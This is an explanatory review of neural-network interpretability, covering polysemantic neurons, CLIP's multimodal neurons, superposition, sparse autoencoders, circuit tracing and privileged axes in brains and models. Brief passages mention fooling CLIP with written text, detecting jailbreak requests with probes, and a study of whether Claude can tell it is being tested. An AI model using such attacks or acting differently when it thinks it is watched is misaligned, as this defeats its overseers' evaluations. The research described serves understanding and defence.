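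Hubel and Wiesel had to guess at the wiring behind their simple cells, but Olah and colleagues could read the weights. A curve detector receives excitation from simpler curve detectors in the previous layers, arranged along the path of the curve, and inhibition from those that prefer the opposite orientation. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to match this account, the new detector behaved much like the original. This is far better evidence than a set of images that strongly activate the neuron, because a wrong account would probably have produced a detector that didn't work.

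Other neurons in the same network were harder to describe. One of them, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images generated to excite it showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it seems to respond to each separately rather than to something they share, such as a resemblance between eyes and headlights. The researchers called such neurons polysemantic.

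A polysemantic neuron differs from one with mixed selectivity. The prefrontal neurons in Rigotti's recordings responded to combinations, whereas neuron 4e:55 fires for any one of several things. Polysemantic neurons make wiring hard to read because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

InceptionV1 sometimes mixes different features in one neuron even when it can tell them apart. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks.

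Researchers also found polysemantic neurons outside vision models. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Mor Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons they examined in a small language model each responded to 3.6 recognisable patterns on average. Such neurons make it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. They are much less of a problem for the claim about features, since "car" may still have its own direction across the dog detectors. But allowing features to be directions also makes the claim hard to refute, because whenever a neuron makes no sense, researchers can look for another direction that does.

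### CLIP and the Halle Berry cell

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) made the most explicit comparison with the human recordings in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI system trained on images from the internet and their accompanying text. One part of CLIP processes images and another processes text, and training pushes the two to give matching outputs for an image and its caption. The researchers examined neurons in the image part, so a neuron that responds to a word is responding to a picture of the written word.

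"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (Goh et al., 2021) examines individual neurons in CLIP using the images that excited each neuron most, images generated to excite it further, and pictures of English words. Its best-known example is a Spider-Man neuron, which it compares with the Halle Berry cell and a neuron from InceptionV1 that detects people.

| Shown | Halle Berry cell | Spider-Man neuron (CLIP) | Person detector (InceptionV1) |
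|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Berry, in and out of costume | Spider-Man in costume; spiders | faces of people |
| Drawings | sketches of Berry | Spider-Man in comics; spider icons | no significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | no significant response |

The InceptionV1 neuron shows that a neuron can recognise people without having this tolerance. The CLIP neuron's range is odd by human standards, though, because it responds both to Spider-Man and to the animal he is named after.

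The researchers studied a neuron for Donald Trump more closely, sorting about 650 images that excited it to different degrees. Over 90 per cent of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and its activation fell below zero for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. The number of people who "excite" the neuron therefore depends on the threshold chosen, as it did for the cells in the medial temporal lobe. Its weaker responses also resemble those of the human cell that fired for both Jennifer Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

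CLIP's neurons and concept cells may respond alike without doing the same job. CLIP has to match pictures with captions, so a neuron that links a politician's face, name, slogans and colleagues is directly useful. Concept cells seem to help people remember events, which CLIP was not doing. Goh and colleagues worried that the term "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into the neurons, and preferred to think of each one as standing for a topic.

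Some neurons responded to things with no sensible connection. One fired for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another fired for Christmas and the word "ass", and a third for actors and velociraptors. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* calls them "conjoined" because their topics appear to overlap superficially, such as in spelling, and then generalize in different directions. The researchers couldn't rule out coincidence. A short experiment could miss the unrelated topics. Someone who tested the first neuron only with photographs of Philadelphia, drawings of it and its written name would have concluded that it was specific to Philadelphia.

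In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 38 interpretable and nine polysemantic with some interpretable parts, and could not yet interpret the other three. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. The judgements may also be biased, since the researchers making them hoped to find meaning in the neurons.

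A list of neurons would also leave out much of what CLIP can recognise. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises by combinations of neurons, not by a single neuron each. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction or on a more complicated shape in activation space.

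CLIP's ability to read made it easy to fool. When researchers wrote "iPod" several times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5 per cent confidence. A neuron for finance responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP call it a piggy bank. This is consistent with CLIP relying on such neurons, but it is weaker evidence than ablation because the added text changes the activity of many neurons at once. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann (2023) later reported more direct evidence from GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. When GPT-J captioned images, some of its neurons turned visual content into related words and had a consistent causal effect on the captions.

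### Stricter counts

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Ella Gale, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues compared several measures of selectivity, mainly on AlexNet, to examine how many of these neurons deserve to be called detectors. Other groups had used different measures and reached different conclusions about how selective units were and whether they mattered.

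A hypothetical unit shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with 100 pictures each, and the unit's activation is 100 for ten of the leopard pictures and 100 of the 99,900 other pictures, and zero for the rest. Its average is 10 for leopards and 0.1 for everything else, so Morcos's index is 9.9/10.1, or 0.98, which is almost perfect. Yet the unit misses 90 per cent of the leopards, and 100 of the 110 pictures that activate it show something else. Gale and her colleagues argued for measures that count both kinds of error, which had long been familiar in perception research. By those measures, even the most selective units were poor object detectors. A poor detector can still be useful to the network. The bed unit would be a poor detector of youth hostels, but removing it lowered the network's accuracy on them by 23 points.

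The search for grandmother cells has continued in networks that don't process images. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave it records of emergency patients and looked for neurons that responded to a single diagnosis or group of diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by how much their activity revealed about it. A neuron's score was the negative logarithm of the share of neurons that did at least as well, so a high rank gave a high score. Its selectivity for a diagnosis was the part of its total score across all diagnoses that came from that one.

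A grandmother cell would have a selectivity close to 1. The highest value found was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations, and the best neurons passed a significance test in only two of the four prediction tasks. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) used a newer version of TabPFN and a test with fewer assumptions. They found that fewer than 1 per cent of neurons responded both strongly and selectively to a particular diagnosis.

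These figures depend on the list of diagnoses. If the list had only two, a neuron equally informative about both would have a selectivity of 0.5. The first search also found a neuron for "transport accidents", a broad category that is more like "faces" than like one particular person. The searches give good reason to doubt that any neuron in TabPFN is devoted exclusively to one diagnosis on the list, but they could not have found a neuron devoted to a pattern that has no diagnostic code.

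## Directions, dictionaries and curved features in language models, 2022–2026

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain artificial neurons like those in vision networks. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

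In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that a feature can lie along a direction that matches no single neuron. This idea became more important for language models because neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large ones. Elhage and colleagues noted this rarity and suspected that these models store more features than they have neurons, which is possible only if the features' directions overlap.

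### Three features in two dimensions

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still store three features there by placing their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer projects the activation onto that feature's direction and sets any negative result to zero. If only feature 1 is active, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two reads as half its true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and all three read as zero.

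| Active features | Activation | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then only one is active in 95 per cent of the cases where at least one is, and in those cases the reading is correct. If each is active half the time, that figure falls to 43 per cent.

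A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would lead a network to such an arrangement. Their network squeezed a list of features, x, into fewer dimensions by multiplying it by a matrix W, and then tried to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

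ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero, and b is a list of constants. In the synthetic data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature slightly activates the ones beside it, and the network learned negative constants that cut off these false activations. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it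 had dimensions.

The researchers also calculated how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |dᵢ|² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here d̂ᵢ is feature i's direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle, the denominator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, so each feature gets two thirds of a dimension, and the three together use both dimensions. In larger networks with equally important features, the values clustered at similar fractions, such as one half for opposite pairs and three quarters for tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be partly specific to their toy networks. They also found that features tend to point in opposite directions if they never occur together, because interference does the least harm there, and to lie at right angles if they do occur together.

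The experiment proves that a network can learn superposition. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers chose the features, made them sparse, and trained the network only to recover them.

Superposition is only one cause of polysemantic neurons. A layer with three features and two neurons has to mix features because it has too few neurons to give each its own. But in the diagonal scheme for redness and roundness, two neurons carried just two features and still mixed them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another way this can happen. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time, and otherwise has to split its prediction evenly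 among three tokens. Its average error, on the usual logarithmic scale, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two situations, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition.

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first tried training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They gave up on making each neuron represent a single feature and instead looked for features in a model they had already trained.

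### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a version with the following encoder and decoder, where x is the activation and fᵢ is the activity of latent i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The encoder computes each latent from a weighted sum of the activation and a constant. The decoder multiplies each latent's activity by that latent's direction, dᵢ, and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the average of

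|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

This is very close to the quantity that Olshausen and Field minimised in the 1990s. Multiplying each activity by the length of its direction replaces their separate control on the size of the patterns.

Olshausen and Field's dictionary described photographs, and the units of their code stood for neurons in the visual cortex. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out, an SAE's dictionary instead describes the activity of a model's neurons, and its latents are meant to represent the hidden causes of that activity.

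The other change is in how the method finds the activities. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best coefficients for each image, so using one pattern could reduce the coefficients of others that overlapped with it. An SAE computes every latent in a single step. In the earlier two-pixel example with patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the search represents the image (3, 4) with the third pattern alone, (3, 0) with the first alone and (0, 4) with the second alone. An encoder can match this for the third latent at one brightness. With weights 5/3 and 5/4 and a constant of −5, the latent gives 5 for (3, 4) and 0 for the other two images. But it also gives 5 for (6, 0), a brighter version of (3, 0) that should give 0. To give 0 for both (3, 0) and (0, 4) at every brightness, the latent would need weights of zero or less, and it would then give 0 for (3, 4) too.

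Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly because it was fast enough to train on 8 billion activations, which made the latents easier to interpret. They also worried that a thorough search might recover features that the language model itself couldn't use. The model's layers compute weighted sums and cut off negative values, much as the SAE's encoder does, so a feature that the encoder can find is more likely to be one the model can use.

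### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent, rising to 98 per cent for the strongest activations. No neuron behaved this way. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, which rarely appear together and so can share a neuron with little interference.

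When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because the SAE had learned it from the activations without any information about its effect on the output. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a latent whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91. But they had picked features that were easy to check, so the example doesn't show how clean a typical latent is. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues had independently reached similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

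In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fired for descriptions of the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and also for pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. To test the latent's effect, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, a procedure called steering. The model then identified itself as the bridge when asked about itself. Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version suggested spending ten dollars on driving across the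 bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

A latent for errors in computer code fired for a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and for mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not for the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers raised the latent's activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault.

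These experiments show that later layers respond to the directions in ways that fit the labels. They give less evidence about what the latents do in normal use, because ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range. As with electrical stimulation of the monkeys' face-selective sites, adding activity shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model needs it.

A latent's label depends on which activations one looks at. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported something similar after having another model rate about a thousand of the latent's activations. The strong ones fitted the label well, but the weak ones included responses to other landmarks and bridges. They had already argued that strong activations affect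 the output most. That is a reasonable defence of the steering results, but it means that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the latent's strongest activations, as "Donald Trump" did for the neuron in CLIP.

To test whether a simpler method would find directions that work as well, the researchers subtracted the model's activity for a few examples without a concept from its activity for a few examples with it. In most cases the resulting direction did not steer the model as expected, even where the latent did. They warned that the simpler method might do better with more examples.

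### Gaps, splits and unstable dictionaries

There is no list of the true features of Claude 3 Sonnet to check a dictionary against. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably missed most of the features, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Making the dictionary larger helped less than its size suggests, because 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2 per cent in the smallest.

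A larger dictionary may also divide a broad feature into several narrow ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. If one dictionary has a single latent for Arabic script and another has several for different parts of Arabic text, it is unclear which dictionary matches the model's own units, or whether the model has such units at all.

A related problem is absorption, in which a latent for a special case takes over part of what a general latent represents and leaves gaps in the general one. For instance, the latent for Arabic script failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where a different Arabic latent fired instead.

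The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "Arabic" and "al-" have directions at right angles, and that the activation for the prefix contains each at strength 1. If each feature has its own latent, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along the diagonal can produce the same activation at strength √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by using the "al-" latent to represent both features and leaving the general Arabic latent inactive. Someone who relied on the general latent to detect Arabic would miss every such prefix, and couldn't discover the gap by looking at that latent's strongest examples.

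Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data also learn substantially different features if they start from different random weights, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Ghosh and colleagues then examined how much additional data would help, using a dictionary trained on 500 million activations as a reference. An SAE trained on only 5 million preserved a language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but in one of their main tests, only 2 per cent of its latents closely matched a latent in the reference. With 50 million activations, the figure rose to 29 per cent.

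An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs well long before its latents become stable. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two dictionaries will converge as the amount of data grows if the data determine a single best dictionary and training finds it. Nobody knows whether either condition holds for a large language model.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the differences. The latents that changed from run to run had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, they fell within low-dimensional regions of activation space that reappeared in each run. Two SAEs could find the same plane but draw different axes in it, as in the two schemes for redness and roundness. This makes the instability less damaging to the claim that SAEs find real structure,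 but it remains a serious problem for treating each latent as one of the model's own units.

SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained, up to 35 per cent of the variance in the case of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, with an SAE's reconstructions, and found that this disturbed the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did, so the unexplained part contains something that the model uses.

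### Harmful requests and the capital of Texas

If SAEs find a model's real concepts, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect users who wanted a model's help to do harm. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on new kinds of request, including harmful ones with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) and harmless ones that looked harmful.

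The standard method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of request. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

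The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful latents should have had less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. They gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. The latents had helped them notice that harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They may not have needed an SAE even for this, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods were about as good at revealing accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

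Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tested a different claim. Even an SAE that divided the activations perfectly into meaningful concepts might not produce better detectors, because a detector that uses few concepts doesn't necessarily work better on new data. Another participant suggested that the model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the labels, which would give a probe trained on the labels an advantage even though the SAE described the model more accurately.

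These replies explain why a few latents might do badly, but they don't easily explain one of DeepMind's other results. An ordinary linear probe trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction also did worse on the new requests than a probe trained on the original activations. The reconstruction probe could use every latent, so the SAE must have lost information about harmful intent. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction is a fault of SAEs.

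He thought they were more promising for removing an unwanted influence when no suitable labels exist. In one task, a program learns to predict people's professions from their biographies and comes to rely on gender. Marks and his colleagues looked through the latents the program used and removed those related to gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but still expected the method to help where no such shortcut exists.

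Defenders could also point to circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. A circuit is a set of connected units that together produce some behaviour. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues replaced a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders. These are related to SAEs, but their latents imitate what the layers compute instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated latents for Texas before answering "Austin". It answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California.

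This is stronger evidence than the Golden Gate demonstration, because the researchers predicted a particular answer rather than just a change of topic. It also revealed an intermediate step that the model hadn't written down. But the researchers still had to simplify large diagrams and group similar latents by hand, and transcoders leave errors of their own. In the exchange with Marks, one researcher who admired this work compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest good hypotheses without finding the directions a model uses. Marks largely agreed, and said he had never needed SAEs to do more.

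In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the DeepMind team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards work that researchers can test on today's models. As one example, he cited Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet can detect when it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complicated methods.

### Days on a circle and characters on a curve

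SAEs assume that each feature is a single direction, along which it can only be stronger or weaker. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues described features that don't fit this assumption. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the activations that each group could reconstruct. In one group, the days of the week formed a circle in the right order, and in another, the months of the year did the same.

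If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. With Monday at 0 degrees, Sunday is at 309. Adding two days to Sunday moves another 103 degrees, past the starting point to Tuesday at 51 degrees. A circle therefore suits calculations in which the count restarts after seven steps. Engels and colleagues gave such problems to two larger language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, the answers tended to change to match. This is evidence that the models use the circle, though it doesn't prove that they calculate by adding angles.

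Two directions, such as horizontal and vertical, can still describe each day's position on the circle. But neither direction means much alone, because most values on one of them match two points on the circle, just as most firing rates on a tuning curve match two angles. The finding therefore fits the idea that networks store features in small, separate parts of activation space, but not the stronger claim that every feature is one direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already called features with several dimensions "quite plausible".

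A 2025 study by Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic followed a curved feature through a whole calculation. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku text whose lines all had about the same maximum width, and studied how it predicts where each line will end. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and then work out whether the next word will fit. If the limit is 80 characters and the line already has 74, a seven-letter word has to go on the next line.

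The researchers found that the running count lies along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. The model would need a hundred or more dimensions to give every count its own, and if it used a single straight line instead, it could not easily keep so many counts distinct without making some activations very large. The winding curve is a compromise in which neighbouring counts have similar activations and counts further apart are easy to distinguish.

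The model represents the maximum width on a similar curve. Some of its attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two line up when the count is a certain distance from the limit. Several heads with different offsets together give an accurate estimate of the space left. The model then represents this estimate and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers confirmed parts of this account by changing the activations. They also found that inserting certain strings of characters into a line disrupted the count.

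An SAE-style dictionary represents the same curve as a set of latents, each of which responds to a limited range of counts. The ranges overlap, much as those of place cells do. Both descriptions are accurate, but the rotation is easy to understand from the curve, while in a list of latents it looks like many unrelated connections. Curves might also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries, because two SAEs could divide the same curve into ranges at different points and so have few matching latents.

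### Back to neurons

Researchers had turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that recent circuit studies had tested neurons unfairly. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them with a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the mixed output as the "neuron" baseline, although only the activations before mixing have a privileged basis.

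Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like does". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, set all but the highest-ranked to their average activity, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. Circuits made from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from the mixed outputs. With a better way of estimating each unit's effect, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced its behaviour on this task almost perfectly. This circuit was as compact as one made of SAE latents, but it needed no dictionary and left no reconstruction error.

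The researchers also repeated the experiment on the capital of Texas, using a different model from Anthropic's. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

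A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues picked the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 may be harder to explain. Even among the 23, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un". They acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results show that neurons are a strong baseline for tracing circuits, but not that each neuron has one meaning.

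They also do not contradict Bricken and colleagues, who compared their latents with the neurons' activations and found no neuron for Arabic script. The two groups studied very different models. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs may favour sparser activity, for example because their MLP neurons multiply two signals, so either one can switch a neuron off. If so, the best unit for interpreting a language model may depend partly on the model's design.

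OpenAI had meanwhile tried to train models whose neurons were easier to interpret. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues described small transformers trained with nearly all connections forced to zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. Bricken's group had limited how many neurons could be active at once, but a neuron could still represent several things. Gao and colleagues limited the connections instead, which makes it harder for a neuron to mix features that later layers need separately.

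Researchers trained language models on Python code, then removed as many units as they could while keeping a model able to do a particular task. One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full. One neuron detected that a quotation mark was present, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string.

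Circuits in these sparse models were much smaller than circuits with the same performance in ordinary models. However, a model with so few connections is less capable than an ordinary model of the same size. This disadvantage was smaller in larger models, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of active connections. Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, has about 8 billion. The researchers also reported early attempts to link a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a readable neuron in the sparse model would produce a corresponding change in the ordinary one.

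## Preferred axes and sparse dictionaries in brain recordings

Bau and colleagues tested whether the units in a layer of AlexNet were special by rotating the layer's axes. Researchers have since run similar tests on brain recordings, and some have fitted sparse dictionaries to such recordings. These studies apply the same measurement to brains and artificial networks, so they test the comparison between the two more directly than the history of either field can.

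### What makes an axis special

A transformer's residual stream, the running total that its layers read and write, has no privileged basis built in. A layer reads the stream's state, x, by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Suppose an engineer rotates the stream with a matrix Q and replaces the layer's weights with WQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. The layer then computes

(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

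which is what it computed before. If the engineer also rotates everything the layers write, the model's outputs stay the same, although each axis of the stream now stands for something else. (This ignores a few smaller operations that treat each axis separately.) Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. Researchers don't look for meaning in the individual numbers, but may subtract the list for "man" from the list for "woman" to get a direction for gender.

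A nonlinear function changes this. If it sets negative values to zero, the point (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). But if the engineer first rotates the point by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), the function doesn't change it, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The result now depends on the axes, which favors features that lie along them. Elhage and colleagues stress that features often don't line up with neurons even so. Biological neurons can't fire at negative rates either, so their axes should also be special to the brain, but researchers have to measure whether features follow them.

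### Do different systems share axes?

Suppose two monkeys each have a redness cell and a roundness cell, and the two properties vary independently. If we pair each cell in one monkey with the most similar cell in the other, their responses correlate perfectly. If we rotate the first monkey's axes by 45 degrees, the best correlation falls to 0.71. Methods that compare only the distances between activity patterns, or only how well weighted sums of one monkey's cells predict each cell in the other, would give the same result in both cases.

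Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such shared axes in several kinds of brain data and in networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found axes that were consistent across individuals, across networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also reported that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring needed to read them.

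*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks contain category-selective units without having any information about what matters to people. The importance of faces and food to people therefore may not explain why brains have units for them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task. On this view, a hard task has few good solutions, so systems that solve it tend to become alike, even in their individual units.

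De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the test to a harder case, the residual streams of 12 language models, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each unit of a target, such as another model, to the single best axis of the tested model. They chose the matches on one set of sentences and measured the correlations on another. They then repeated this after random rotations.

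| Target | Average correlation, original axes | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The brain data came from nine people who read sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The original axes did better for every model and every target in the table. They also usually matched linguistic properties better, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. The differences are consistent but very small. A correlation of 0.065 means one unit accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in a voxel's response.

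De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best matches. On sentences not used in the search, it did much better than the original axes on other models and on linguistic properties, and somewhat better on the brain data. A single rotation worked about as well for all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate one for each. So the original axes are better than random ones, but most of the structure lies along other directions. By the same measure, the original axes are much closer to the best ones in sensory cortex and vision networks than in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language models have to reuse the same units for grammar, meaning and reasoning, which would favour more mixing.

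The preference for the original axes mostly comes from training. In pairs of small models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, the advantage began at about 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero, and grew to 0.014. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method that scales the change to each weight separately, which makes the original axes special. The MLP neurons, which do have a privileged basis, might also cause the stream to have preferred axes. De Varda and colleagues did not test either explanation.

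Shared axes don't prove that two systems compute in the same way. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that easier features tend to dominate a network's activity, so two systems can match well overall while sharing only some of their features.

### Smiles and ages in single face cells

Chang and Tsao had described each face cell's axis using 50 statistical dimensions. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, asked whether the cells' own axes correspond to properties people can name. They used recordings of 159 cells from a face patch in two monkeys shown 2,100 photographs of faces.

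They compared the cells with a β-VAE, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. A penalty weighted by β pushes the numbers to vary independently. This training can produce "disentangled" units, each of which controls one property of the picture, such as age or the presence of a smile. The names given to these properties are approximate. When 300 people chose labels for 11 such units from 17 options, an average of 32 per cent chose the most popular label, compared with about 12 per cent expected by chance.

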